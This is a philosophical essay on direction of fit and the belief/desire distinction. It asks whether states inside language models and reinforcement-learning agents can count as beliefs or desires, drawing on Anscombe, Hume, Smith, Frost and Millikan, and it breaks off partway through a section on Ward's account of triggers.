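# Belief, Desire and Direction of Fit in AI Systems

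## Belief, desire and the parts of an AI system

People usually explain an action by naming a desire and a belief of whoever acted. Nora fills the kettle because she wants tea and believes that boiling water is the way to get it. Her belief would give her no reason to fill the kettle if she didn't want tea, and she might want tea but never fill the kettle if she lacked the belief. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), which also gives the most widely held theory of what a desire is. On that theory, a desire is a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring the desired thing about, so desire can't be defined without mentioning belief.

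People explain software in the same way. A coding agent is a language model that works on code with little supervision. Suppose it runs a project's tests, sees one fail, changes a line in a file and runs the tests again. Anyone watching would say that it wants the tests to pass and believes the fault was in that line. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such a system into the language model and a "harness", an ordinary program that writes the model's prompts, runs the tools the model calls for and returns the results to it in a loop. Neither part has a component labelled "belief" or "desire".

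For some philosophers, it does not matter what inside an AI system functions as a belief or a desire. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes dispositionalism, on which a language agent has beliefs and desires if its behavioural dispositions, taken together, are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Other philosophers want to know what inside the system plays each role, so they need an account of how the roles differ.

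### The shopper and the detective

The usual account starts from a story in *Intention* (1957), by the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Frost (2012) quotes it at length in *Mental Capacities and Their Imperfect Exercises*. A man goes round town with a shopping list, either his own or one his wife gave him. A detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up with the same words.

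Suppose the shopper's list has "butter" on it but he buys margarine. The mistake is in what he did, and he can't fix it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the detective's list, and changing the word does fix it. The words on the two lists may be identical, so nobody could tell which is which by reading them. The lists differ in what they are for, and in whether the list or the basket has to change when the two don't match.

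Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit: which side is at fault when a state of mind and the world do not match. Belief has the mind-to-world direction, so when Nora believes there is milk and there is none, the belief should change. Desire has the world-to-mind direction. If she wants milk and there is none, the remedy is to get some. (The labels are a trap. Holton (2009), in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, uses "mind-world" for desire, the reverse of the usage here.)

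Anscombe had a narrower purpose. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she was writing about the knowledge people have of their own intentional actions without observing themselves, and that the name "direction of fit" came later. Frost adds that her shopper's list expresses an intention or an order. Later philosophers, including John Searle and Mark Platts, replaced the intention or order with desire. The change matters because a man who buys margarine against his own intention has made a mistake, but a man who wants sunshine and gets rain has not, and it is odd to say that the weather has. The main difficulty in defining direction of fit is saying what "at fault" means in such a case.

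### Hume's claim and the two Humean theses

David Hume had drawn a starker contrast two centuries earlier. *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40, reproduced by Hume Texts Online) describes a passion, Hume's word for both desires and emotions, as "an original existence" that copies nothing. An idea is a copy, and it is false when it disagrees with what it copies. Hume wrote that being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five foot high does, so anger cannot contradict truth.

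Hume used this to support a conclusion he had already reached on other grounds, that reason alone never moves the will. Reasoning can show that one thing causes another, but the discovery doesn't move a person who is indifferent to both. A merchant adds up his accounts because he already wants to pay what he owes, and the arithmetic only guides how he acts on that desire.

Hume's claim that a passion refers to nothing is too strong if taken literally. Nora's desire is for tea, and she cares whether she drinks a cup soon or merely owns one. Most theories now treat a desire as a desire for some state of affairs, so it does represent something. Hume's contrast still holds in that a desire does not represent its object as already being the case, so Nora's desire for tea is not false while her cup is empty.

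Present-day Humeans usually hold two theses.

1. There is no action without a desire. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, makes this exact: action requires a desire and a means-end belief (a belief that doing this will bring about that), and it requires no other mental state.
2. No belief is also a desire. They are distinct states, and a person could in principle have any given belief without any given desire.

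The theses are easy to confuse. In *The Many Faces of Besire Theory*, Edwards (2011) adopts a list from the philosopher David Brink that states them separately. One item is that motivation involves a desire, and another is that no belief is necessarily connected with any desire.

Even "no action without a desire" is a stronger claim than Hume's starting point. Holton observes that the tradition moved from the thought that beliefs are not enough to move anyone to the claim that desires are necessary. The second doesn't follow from the first, since something else, perhaps an intention, might supply what the belief lacks. Holton also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "desire" means whatever led someone to act, then every action involves a desire, but the thesis is uninformative. The warning applies with more force to machines, where it is very tempting to use "goal" for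 whatever produced the output.

The second thesis denies that there are besires. J. E. J. Altham coined the word in 1986 for a single state that both represents how things are and motivates action. Suppose a woman judges that she ought to keep a promise. A Humean would say she has a belief about what is right and a separate desire, perhaps to do what is right or to keep her neighbours' good opinion. A besire theorist would say that her judgement about what is right is itself her motivation to act. Edwards stresses that a besire is a single state, so a belief and a desire that happen to occur together do not make a besire if she might have had either without the other.

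A besire theorist can accept that every action needs a desire, because a besire counts as one. Others reject Hume's view without appealing to besires. The index PhilPapers describes rationalists who think that believing one is morally obliged to give $200 to Oxfam can by itself produce a desire to give it. On their view, the belief and the desire are separate states, and no earlier desire is needed. The Humean view is still dominant, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), though Thomas Nagel, John McDowell and T. M. Scanlon are among those who reject it.

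### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) uses the example of "To be or not to", after which a model would give "be" the highest probability.

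Training runs the model over a vast amount of existing text, often trillions of words. At each place in the text the model incurs a penalty, small if it gave a high probability to the token that really comes next and large if it gave a low one. The loss for a passage is the sum of these penalties:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, which the training program repeatedly adjusts in small steps to reduce the loss. A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, while one given probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 and one given 0.01 adds about 4.6. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same sum without the minus sign, averaged over the training text, as a quantity to maximise. A model with only this training is called a base model.

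The model writes nothing during this stage. To generate text, a separate program picks a token, typically at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result. A base model's output is a plausible continuation of the text, which is often not what the user wanted. Given a quiz question, it may continue with another question instead of an answer, because quizzes often list one question after another.

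Post-training turns a base model into an assistant or an agent. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same kind of loss but applies it to good responses to sample prompts. Reinforcement learning follows, with a different kind of objective. *Select and Improve* (2026) explains that fine-tuning raises the probability of responses in a fixed collection, while reinforcement learning raises the expected score of responses that the model itself produces. The score can encode people's preferences, breaches of some constraint or the result of an automatic check (*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, 2026). Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, says that fine-tuning teaches form, tuning on preferences teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a program, such as a unit test, teaches judgement. For the coding agent, the program might well be a test suite like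 the one it later tries to satisfy.

### Policy, reward, value function and world model

A small example can introduce the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. A robot starts in the bottom-left square of a three-by-three grid, with a charger in the top-right square. On each turn, the robot moves one square up, down, left or right.

The reward is the number that training or planning is meant to maximize. Here it is 1 for the move that reaches the charger, where the run ends, and 0 for every other move. Each move of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9, which favors shorter routes. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each square, for instance "go up to the top row, then right". A world model predicts the result of each action, such as that moving up from the start leads to the square above it. A value function estimates the total future reward from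 each square. For a robot that always takes a shortest route, the values are as follows.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.9 | 1 | charger |
| Middle row | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Bottom row | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Q is the same estimate for taking an action in a square. In the centre square, Q is 0.9 for moving up and about 0.73 for moving left, which wastes time.

The world model looks much like a belief. If somebody builds a wall above the starting square, the prediction is wrong and ought to change. The reward looks more like a desire, because the robot's failure to reach the charger would not show that the reward of 1 was an error. A robot that plans with both parts is close to what Hume described. Its owner can send it to a different corner by changing the reward but not the world model.

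But the robot could manage equally well with only a policy, an arrow in each square. No arrow represents the grid's layout separately from the robot's destination, and changing the destination means redrawing many arrows. The value function is even harder to classify. The figure of 0.81 is an estimate and, like a forecast, can be mistaken. Yet a robot that simply takes the action with the highest Q needs nothing else to make it act, so the value function has the best claim of all the parts to be a besire.

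A trained language model is a policy, which *Select and Improve* treats as a function from prompts to probabilities of responses. The reward function is used in training and is normally absent once the model is deployed. Some training methods also fit a value function alongside the model, but the popular method GRPO does not, as Verma notes. So if the coding agent has a desire that the tests pass, one has to look for it in the network's weights and activity, or in the text the harness supplies.

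### Three questions

Frost reviews the main attempts to define direction of fit and concludes that the very idea is hopeless, even though the two shopping lists make the distinction look easy. If Frost is right, it is unclear what it means to ask whether a network contains a state with the world-to-mind direction, and the question needs rewording before any experiment could answer it.

*Does AI behaviour need two kinds of state, or can one state do both jobs?* The Humeans could be right about people without settling this question. Sinhababu defends the Humean theory only as a truth about human psychology, and thinks it is not a necessary truth about agents in general. So even if Nora needs a belief and a separate desire, the coding agent might not.

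When a base model's predictions disagree with its training text, training changes the model to fit the text, much as a detective corrects his record to match what a shopper buys. Millière and Buckner would still think it too quick to conclude that the model can hold only something like beliefs. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from how a model was trained that all it does is predict tokens. That inference overlooks post-training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the network came to do. People with aims of their own also wrote most of the text, and a model may have to keep track of what is on a shopper's list to predict him well. That would still be a belief about the shopper, though, and it would take a further argument to show that the model has desires of its own.

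## How direction of fit has been defined, and the objections

The obvious way to explain "at fault" is to say which side ought to change. Mark Platts did this in *Ways of Meaning* (1979), and Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, calls the result the standard analysis. On this analysis, a false belief has a decisive failing, so the believer should discard it. A desire has no failing merely because the world does not match it, and the world, "crudely", should change instead. John Searle put the idea in terms of responsibility in *Intentionality* (1983). Nora can fix a false belief about milk just by changing it, but she can't fix an unsatisfied desire for milk just by dropping it. Kissine (2007), in *Direction of Fit*, quotes Searle's comparison with shoes. Cinderella, out shopping, looks for a shoe to fit her foot, whereas the prince looks for a foot to fit the shoe.

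Neither Searle nor Platts went much further. Searle thought nobody could analyse the notion in other terms, and Platts doubted its value because he suspected that all desires contain some element of belief. Frost calls these "no theory" theories and asks what Platts is glossing over with the word "crudely". The "should" in the definition can't be moral, because a man may want to commit murder out of mere curiosity, and there is no moral sense in which the world should change to suit him. If "should" means only that he has a reason to act, the definition seems to imply that every desire gives its owner decisive reason to satisfy it, which hardly anyone believes.

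Kissine finds a different gap in Searle's account. Suppose Nora believes it will rain tomorrow, her neighbour wants it to rain tomorrow, and the day is dry. In both cases the world failed to turn out as the state of mind represented it. Replying that only Nora was wrong assumes the difference Searle set out to explain. His remark about putting matters right describes how sensible people behave once they discover the mismatch, but it doesn't explain what made Nora's state a belief before then.

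### Regarding something as true

Velleman (1992), in *The Guise of the Good*, thinks direction of fit shouldn't be defined by whether the attitude or the world is at fault when the two don't match. A detective might assume, for the sake of argument, that the butler did it. If the butler is innocent, neither the assumption nor the world is at fault, because nobody needed them to match. Yet an assumption is clearly more like a belief than an intention.

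Velleman defines direction of fit by how a person regards a proposition. Someone who believes, assumes or fantasizes that p regards p as true, if only in imagination, while someone who desires, hopes or wishes that p regards p as something to be made true. Belief differs from assumption and fantasy in how the person's mind regulates it. A person keeps a belief until the evidence turns against it, an assumption while it helps the argument, and a fantasy while it excites or consoles. Similarly, people can wish for what they know to be impossible but can desire only what seems attainable.

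Archer also separates direction of fit from the question of when a person ought to revise a mental state, and explains it by the role the state can play in inference. "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, the professor is away" together imply that the professor is away. This conclusion no longer follows if the order "Shut the office door!" replaces the first sentence. Assumptions and fantasies can serve as premises, as beliefs can, but desires can't.

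This separation matters for language models, since a model continuing a detective story may represent the butler as guilty without believing anything about a butler. But "regards as to be made true" is not much easier to look for in a network than "desires". Frost reports that Velleman later distinguished beliefs, which are caused by what they represent, from choices, which cause what they represent. This difference would be easier to check, but it is too crude as it stands. The belief that a relationship isn't working can help to end it, and tomorrow's weather doesn't cause today's belief about it.

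### Smith's test

Michael Smith, in a 1987 paper and then in *The Moral Problem* (1994), defined direction of fit by what would happen to a state if the person had a certain perception. His definition doesn't use "ought". As Law explains in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (2007), Smith planned to use belief and desire in an account of normative judgement, so he couldn't build norms into them at the start.

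- A belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not-p.
- A desire that p tends to last through such a perception, and disposes the person to bring it about that p.

If Nora believes there is milk in the fridge and then sees that there is none, she stops believing it. If she instead wants there to be milk in the fridge, she still wants it after seeing that there is none, and she goes to the shop. Smith defined direction of fit by this difference and used the definition to defend Hume's view of motivation. He called the definition rough, and Frost points out a footnote in which Smith says he would prefer to talk about whole packages of dispositions. Still, the rough version is the one people argue about, and it has the merit that counterexamples could refute it.

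The best-known attack comes from Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*. They begin by asking why Smith's definition mentions a perception. Facts that nobody has noticed don't dislodge beliefs, so Nora can go on believing there is milk until she opens the fridge. Something has to bring the fact into her mind. Smith can't say that a belief does this, because he is trying to define belief. Nor can he say that Nora perceives *that* there is no milk, since nobody would describe her that way unless she believed it. He therefore uses the odd phrase "a perception with the content that not p", which covers an appearance she may or may not trust.

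But an appearance need not change a person's beliefs if she doesn't trust it. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on the road on a hot day has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. Smith therefore faces a dilemma. His definition is circular if the perception is or involves a belief. If the perception is a mere appearance, the definition gives wrong answers, because a person loses the old belief only if she takes the appearance to be accurate.

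Sobel and Copp support this with three examples. Fred is sure it won't rain, even though he admits that the black clouds make it look as if it will. Nicole grants that the problem of evil makes it appear that God does not exist, but she still believes that God exists. Jim believes that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance could change his mind. On Smith's definition, Fred and Nicole seem merely to wish for what they say they believe, and Jim doesn't believe that 2 + 2 = 4.

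Sue is the reverse case. She supports the 49ers, an American football team, but changes teams whenever hers begins to lose. Her desire that they win disappears when she sees them losing, so by Smith's test it looks like a belief. Sobel and Copp argue that even if she really wants to be on the winning side, whichever side that is, she can only get this by wanting a particular team to win, and that desire still disappears when the team begins to lose. Law adds a more serious example from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women rated their health above the men's although it was no better. Sen suggested that the women were content because they knew health care was less available to them than to the men. Law takes this to mean that they had stopped wanting it.

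### Replies on Smith's behalf

Law also sets out the best defence of Smith before rejecting it. "Tends to" may refer to a disposition that something else can block. Sugar is soluble even if a particular lump doesn't dissolve because the water is already saturated. Similarly, Nicole's belief might tend to give way even though her other convictions prevent it from doing so. This seems a fair answer to the cases of Nicole and Fred.

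It does less well with illusions. Law imagines drawing two lines on a board, measuring them to make sure they are equal, and then adding the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one line look longer. His belief that the lines are equal doesn't waver, and he sees no reason to think it has a hidden tendency to waver. A defender could insist that there must be some slight tendency, because otherwise nothing would make the appearance one of unequal lines. Sobel and Copp answer this reply with the driver, who feels no pull at all. The exchange is inconclusive. A novice driver might well be fooled, so a defender could say that experience has blocked the tendency rather than removed it. But if the tendency never shows itself in the experienced driver, it is of little use as a test of what she believes.

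Smith also suggested that betting behavior can identify awkward desires. Someone who desires that p will be willing to buy tickets in a lottery that has p as the prize. Beliefs don't lead people to do that, so Sue's willingness to buy would mark her state as a desire after all. Sobel and Copp reply that no lottery could offer what Sue wants. She wants her team to beat its opponents in a real contest, and an official who awarded them the win would not give her that.

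Two repairs to the definition nearly work. One replaces the appearance with a perception that the person counts as evidence against p. Such a perception would put at least some pressure on the belief, even if the belief survived. But counting something as evidence against p means believing that it is evidence against p, so the definition is circular again.

The other repair allows the incoming state to be any state with the content that not-p. It fails because minds hold states other than beliefs and desires. If they held only those two, beliefs could be identified as the states that get driven out, since a new belief that not-p tends to drive out the belief that p, while people often keep conflicting desires. But a new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to visit it, and settled contentment at never having seen Paris tends to drive out the desire to see it.

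*A State of Besire* (2021) also replaces perception with evidence, but takes the strength of the evidence into account. In one example, Brown's boss tells him that he won't get a raise. Brown immediately stops believing he will get one, but he may keep hoping until he sees his next pay cheque. Hope therefore survives strong evidence, as desire does, but gives way to conclusive evidence, as belief does. The paper concludes that hope has both directions of fit. A more cautious conclusion would be that persistence comes in degrees, so a yes-or-no test is bound to misclassify some states.

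How much the circularity matters depends on what Smith was trying to do. Lloyd Humberstone, a philosopher with a rival definition, saw no problem in Smith's account relying on the notion of belief, because he didn't take Smith to be analysing that notion. Sobel and Copp read Smith as answering the question "What is a desire?", and a circular answer to that question is useless. They leave open whether belief and desire can be defined by what the states do, but they argue that a workable definition would need many differences of role, including the inferences each state takes part in, rather than a single contrast in direction.

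### Humberstone's intentions about one's own states

Humberstone's own account, published in 1992, finds the missing "ought" in the person's mind. Anyone who believes that p also intends not to believe it if it is false, and anyone who wants p also intends that p should come about. Frost gives the notation:

$$\text{Belief: } \mathrm{Intend}(\neg Bp \,/\, \neg p) \qquad\qquad \text{Desire: } \mathrm{Intend}(p \,/\, Wp)$$

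Here $Bp$ means that the person believes p, $Wp$ means that she wants p to be true, and the slash means "given that". The intention on the left is to not believe p, given that p is false. The intention on the right is that p be true, given that she wants it to be. These intentions are second-order, meaning they concern the person's own beliefs and desires, and Humberstone thinks they are part of what makes those states beliefs and desires. On this account, a false belief is "at fault" because it fails by the believer's own standards, since she intended not to have any false beliefs.

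Unwelcome desires are a problem for Humberstone's account, which uses intentions to explain both directions of fit. A man who is giving up smoking may badly want a cigarette and have no intention of getting one. Humberstone saw the problem and said that "intend" was the wrong word, but according to Frost he never supplied the right one. Frost also objects that an intention itself has the world-to-mind direction of fit, so Humberstone has assumed one of the things he meant to define.

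Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone faces a problem similar to the standard one for Smith. Such a problem could arise because Nora's intention not to believe there is milk if there is none can't take effect until something in her registers that there is none. If what registers it is a belief, the definition is circular, and if it is a mere appearance, she may rightly ignore it. The definition is also very demanding. Even if a robot corrected its map perfectly every time it met a wall, the map would not be a belief on Humberstone's account unless the robot had intentions about it.

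### Norms between states of mind

In 1998 Nick Zangwill returned to defining direction of fit by norms, but used norms that connect one state of mind with another. As Sobel and Copp report his proposal, a state with the content that p is a belief only if a perceptual experience that p would rationalize it (make it rational to some extent), and a desire only if it would by itself rationalize an intention to bring p about.

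One of Sobel and Copp's two objections to any account of this sort is that it assumes things it isn't entitled to assume. If the norm links the mind with the world, people ought to believe p only if p is true but may properly desire p when it isn't. But desires can be satisfied or unsatisfied, so the definition would have to explain how satisfaction differs from truth. Zangwill himself agrees that this is a problem. If the norm instead links the belief with a perceptual experience, the old dilemma returns, because the experience has to bear on the belief exactly as another belief would, without being one.

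Their other objection is that normative accounts get the explanation backwards. Murder is wrong because of facts about the killing that are not themselves moral facts. Similarly, a state ought to be responsive to evidence because it is a belief, so that norm can't be what makes it a belief. Beliefs and desires must therefore differ in some underlying way that is not normative, and an account of direction of fit should identify that difference.

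Zangwill (2009), in *Normativity and the Metaphysics of Mind*, offers a reply to both. A man who seems to see a dagger has some reason to believe there is a dagger in front of him, even if he knows he is hallucinating. His other reasons outweigh this one, so overall he ought not to believe it. An appearance can therefore bear on belief even when the person distrusts it. This answers the dilemma better than any reply open to Smith, because an outweighed reason can exist without affecting what anyone does, while it is hard to believe in a tendency that never affects anything. Law objects that beliefs ought to give way only to perceptions that are accurate, or that the person has no independent reason to doubt, which is just the old advice to proportion belief to the evidence. Zangwill could accept this as an account of what a person ought to believe after weighing all the reasons.

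Zangwill distinguishes a strong and a weak view of how belief relates to its norms. On the strong view, which he held in 1998, having a belief consists in being subject to certain norms. On the weak view, which he now prefers, belief has a non-normative nature from which the norms necessarily follow. The weak view answers Sobel and Copp's objection by conceding most of it. It may well be essential to belief that evidence bears on it, but we still need an account of belief's underlying nature to tell whether a given state is a belief.

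On Gregory's definition, the simplest of the normative ones, beliefs are states that people have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give people reason to change the world. Paar (2025), in *Normative Direction of Fit in Fitting Attitude Theories of Value*, quotes the exact definition of desire: a state is a desire that p if, supposing p is false, it gives the person a "subjective reason" to make p true. A subjective reason is, roughly, one that counts from the person's own point of view. The would-be murderer is not a serious problem for this definition, since he can have such a reason even though he ought not to act on it and nobody ought to help him.

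Gregory argues that the definition survives two of Sobel and Copp's objections, and Paar thinks it improves on both Smith's and Humberstone's. The main question is whether desires give reasons of this sort. Velleman accepts that having a desire can justify an action, but he denies that the desire gives the person access to the justification, because a person may be unaware of a desire that is motivating him.

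In a later paper, *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory describes the directions of fit as two roles that a state can play: being sensitive to evidence, and having the power to motivate. On this description, one state can play both roles, as long as it plays them towards different propositions. A person's belief that they have reason to drink tea, for example, could respond to evidence about that reason and also move them to drink the tea.

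### Smith's test applied to a robot

The robot from the three-by-three grid illustrates how far Smith's test can be applied when someone knows how the system works. The robot starts in the bottom-left square and has two stores. One is a map that lists which moves between squares are open, and the other holds the target, "top-right". One program updates the map from the sensors, and another uses the map to plan the shortest route to the target.

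For the map, let p be "the way up from the starting square is open". If somebody builds a wall there and the robot bumps into it, the bump sensor gives a reading with the content that not-p. The program then overwrites the entry, so the entry behaves as a belief should. For the target store, let p be "the robot is in the top-right square". The position sensor reports that the robot is in the bottom-left square, which again has the content that not-p. This entry behaves as a desire should, because it stays unchanged and the planner moves the robot until p is true.

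Sobel and Copp's dilemma is a minor problem here. The sensor reading has its own place in memory before the program writes anything to the map, so an engineer can identify it without asking what the robot believes. The dilemma returns if the sensor is unreliable. A sensible program would ignore one bump that contradicted fifty clear runs, so the map entry would survive, like the driver's belief that the road is dry. One could restrict the test to readings that the program accepts, but accepting a reading is writing it to the map, which makes the test circular. The circularity is harmless here only because the engineer already knows which store is the map.

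Even with labels, whether the entry counts as a belief or a desire depends on what it means. Suppose the owner moves the charger to the top-left square while the robot watches, and the program changes the target entry to match. The entry was changed because it conflicted with a perception, so by Smith's test it was a belief about where the charger is. The robot's desire to reach the charger is in the planning program, which always directs the robot to the square named in the entry.

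A single neural network, trained to turn sensor readings directly into moves, could replace the stores and programs and find the charger just as reliably. Smith's test starts from a state with the content that p, but in the network it is unclear what content a state has. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever the charger is in the top-right square. If the robot always headed for the charger during training, the same pattern also appears whenever the robot is heading for that square. The pattern might represent that the charger is there, or that the robot is there, which is what the robot is working to bring about. A reading that shows the robot still in the bottom-left square contradicts only the second content, so the researcher can't interpret the pattern's persistence after this reading until they have decided what the pattern represents.

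The other steps need adjusting too. The network has no separate moment at which it accepts a reading. If it also works out each move afresh from the current readings, no state lasts long enough for anyone to see whether it persists. This is a limited problem, because Smith's definition is about what *would* happen. The researcher can run the same network twice, with and without the contrary reading, and compare the activity, which nobody can do with Nora.

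The normative definitions don't solve this problem. An engineer can say that the labelled map ought to match the room, because she built it for that purpose, but nobody gave the pattern in the network a purpose. On Zangwill's weak view, the norms follow from what the pattern is, which is what is in doubt. Gregory's definition applies only if the robot has reasons from its own point of view, which is at least as hard to establish as whether it has desires. The researcher would do better to set up runs in which the charger is in one square and the robot is heading for another, and see whether the pattern matches the charger's location or the robot's destination.

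## Whether the two directions of fit are one kind of thing

Each proposed definition of direction of fit has had problems, and Frost thinks no better one will be found. He argued in a 2012 dissertation, and again in a 2014 article, that belief and desire differ too much for "direction of fit" to name anything they share.

"Uphill" and "downhill" are two directions of one relation. The church is uphill from the shop because it is higher, and the shop is downhill from the church for the same reason, so nobody needs a separate theory of downhill. To speak of two directions of fit is to suggest that belief and desire are related in this way. Frost writes the suggestion as one relation with its terms swapped:

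$$\text{Belief: } \mathrm{OughtToFit}(\text{mind}, \text{world}) \qquad\qquad \text{Desire: } \mathrm{OughtToFit}(\text{world}, \text{mind})$$

If this were right, it would explain why there are exactly two directions, since two terms have only two orders. But the two lines would then have to differ only in the order of their terms. Platts's lines also differ in another way, because he qualifies his claim about desire with "crudely" but not his claim about belief.

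### Where the swap fails

The "ought" has to be the same in both lines, and Frost considers several possible meanings. It can't be about what is good for anyone or what helps a species survive, because a comforting or useful belief can still be false. It can't be explained in terms of reasons or rationality either, because that would require already knowing how reasons for believing differ from reasons for acting, which the theory was meant to explain.

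The best remaining candidate is a bare standard of correctness, like the one the score of Beethoven's Hammerklavier sonata sets for a performance. The philosopher Gideon Rosen doubts that such a standard is a norm, since a pianist may have good reason to play wrong notes, for instance to amuse someone. Frost treats such a standard as a limiting case of a norm.

Even this thin standard applies to every belief but not to every state on the desire side. Every belief is correct or incorrect, because what the person believes is either true or not. In Anscombe's example, a man sets out to buy shark tackle in Oxford, where no shop sells it. He never begins to buy any, so there is no purchase to assess. A theorist could limit the standard to actual attempts, but then it would no longer apply to states of mind in general.

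Beliefs and intentions also have different kinds of object. Nora believes *that there is milk* but intends *to buy milk*, and "to buy milk" is neither true nor false. Philosophers usually remove this difference by treating her intention as an attitude to the proposition that she buys milk. Even then, she can believe almost anything but can intend only what she might do. A theorist who drops this limit must allow her to intend that 2 + 2 = 4. Belief and intention could then be swapped while the proposition stayed the same, but the theory would no longer explain how intention is connected to action.

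This last problem is more serious for intention than for desire, because Nora can want rain tomorrow as easily as she can believe it will rain. Someone who defines direction of fit for desire alone could therefore accept the wide range of objects. Frost would reply that philosophers wanted the notion to understand action, and a desire for rain needn't lead to any.

### A state and an event

Frost traces the failure to the idea of making demands on the world. A man who can no longer get into last year's jeans might complain that they ought to fit him. If he means to criticise the jeans themselves, he is being petulant, since jeans can't notice the mismatch or do anything about it. Demands on believers and agents make sense because believers can respond to evidence and agents can correct what they are doing. On the practical side, we therefore assess somebody's action, which is not part of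 the world outside the mind.

On Frost's reading, Anscombe never held a theory of direction of fit. She contrasted the detective's mistake in judgement with the shopper's mistake in performance. A belief is a state that is correct if it is true, while a performance is an event that is correct if the person does what he set out to do. The mistakes also differ in timing, since a false belief is mistaken for as long as it lasts, but a shopper halfway round the shop hasn't made a mistake just because he doesn't have the butter yet.

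Anscombe's example of a mistake in performance is someone who says "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. Frost points out that this need not involve a false belief, because a thumb can slip. Desires don't set a comparable standard for action, since a man who fails to act on an unwelcome urge to kill has not made a mistake.

An observer could apply this standard to the coding agent without first finding a desire inside it. If the agent set out to edit one file and changed another, it made a mistake in performance. But the observer needs to know what the agent set out to do. The observer may be able to tell from the user's instruction, and if not, has to return to the question about the agent's internal states.

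### What a defender can keep

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum is more sympathetic to the notion, but he also doubts that it can explain what philosophers want it to explain. He thinks it is best understood as a difference between the ideals that guide two kinds of thinking. One kind leads from how things appear to a settled belief, and the other makes the corresponding move in practical thought. He argues that nobody can state this difference without circularity, so it can't define belief and desire. He also argues that it doesn't explain Anscombe's story, which he takes to be about two mistakes in inference. The shopper makes a mistake in moving from a general description, "butter", to a particular packet, while the detective makes one in moving from a particular packet to a general description.

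A defender might answer Frost by giving up the symmetry. Miracchi and Carter (2022), in *Refitting the mirrors*, list four ideas that usually go together:

- Mental states have one of two directions of fit.
- Success for a state consists in a fit in its own direction.
- The state ought to fit the world, or the world ought to fit the state.
- Every state on one side has a mirror image on the other.

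Frost's argument counts most strongly against the fourth idea. In 2000 Timothy Williamson paired knowledge with action and belief with desire, but in 2017 he replaced desire with intention because practical reasoning ends in an intention, not another desire. His revision is independent evidence that the fourth idea is weak, since an obvious mirror image of belief should have been easier to find. Miracchi and Carter would go further than dropping that idea, because they argue that many attitudes and purposeful activities are subject to norms in both directions.

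Archer's definition by role in inference does better because it avoids Frost's difficulties over the "ought". But it only sorts attitudes into two groups, and gives no reason to think they are opposites.

Whether the two directions of fit are one kind of thing affects whether a single state could play the role of both belief and desire. As Frost notes, philosophers have argued that no state can have both directions of fit, and have used this to support the Humean theory of motivation. The argument seems plausible if we think of the directions as opposites, like uphill and downhill. But if they are merely different, as being red is different from being heavy, a single state might have both. Humeans may still be right that no state does, but they need a further argument.

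### Descriptive and directive representations

Some philosophers of mind draw the distinction without the metaphor of fit. Butlin's *Directive Content* (2021) allows that a representation may have descriptive content, directive content or both. Ward (2026) quotes Butlin's definition in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*. Descriptive content presents things as being a certain way, and is true or false. Directive content specifies what the system using the representation is to do, and is satisfied or unsatisfied. A street map has descriptive content, and the instructions for assembling a wardrobe have directive content.

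These definitions fit maps and instructions well, but they don't settle what a state inside a brain or machine must do to have either kind of content. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, proposed an answer based on what she calls a proper function. A thing's proper function is, roughly, what earlier things of its type did that explains why the type still exists. For example, the eyeblink reflex has the function of keeping foreign matter out of the eye, even though most blinks keep nothing out.

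On Millikan's account, a representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what it represents, as a blueprint guides a builder. It is descriptive if the systems that use it need it to be true for it to help them in the normal way. For example, if Nora believes there is an umbrella in the hall closet, her belief can help her stay dry in the way such beliefs normally help only if there is an umbrella in the closet.

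Millikan says that function makes a representation directive but does not make one descriptive. Her account is therefore asymmetric in the way Frost thinks any accurate account must be, and this is not a flaw. It also covers desires that will never bring about their own satisfaction, such as a desire for rain or a desire to square the circle. Such desires can still have the function of bringing it about, and an unsatisfied desire for rain doesn't imply that the weather is at fault. On her account, some representations are both descriptive and directive, such as a hen's food call to her chicks.

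Applying the account to a trained network is harder. The function of a pattern of activity would presumably depend on which of its effects during training caused it to be kept. A researcher can inspect every weight in the finished network and still not know that history.

### Ward's triggers

Ward's account depends on how a system works now. She starts from the philosopher William Ramsey's challenge to say what a state must do in a system to count as a representation. Reacting reliably to something isn't enough, since the immune system reacts reliably to infections without representing them. Ward thinks philosophers have met this challenge only for descriptive states, and that it is just as easy to wrongly count states that shape what a system does as representations.

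She calls the states that need to be excluded "triggers". In an example she takes from Carolyn Price, the heart squeezes and the blood carries oxygen round the body, but it would be strange to say that the heart commands the blood to do so. Similarly, when a motoneuron in the spinal cord fires, it causes a muscle to contract, and describing the firing as an instruction explains nothing further.

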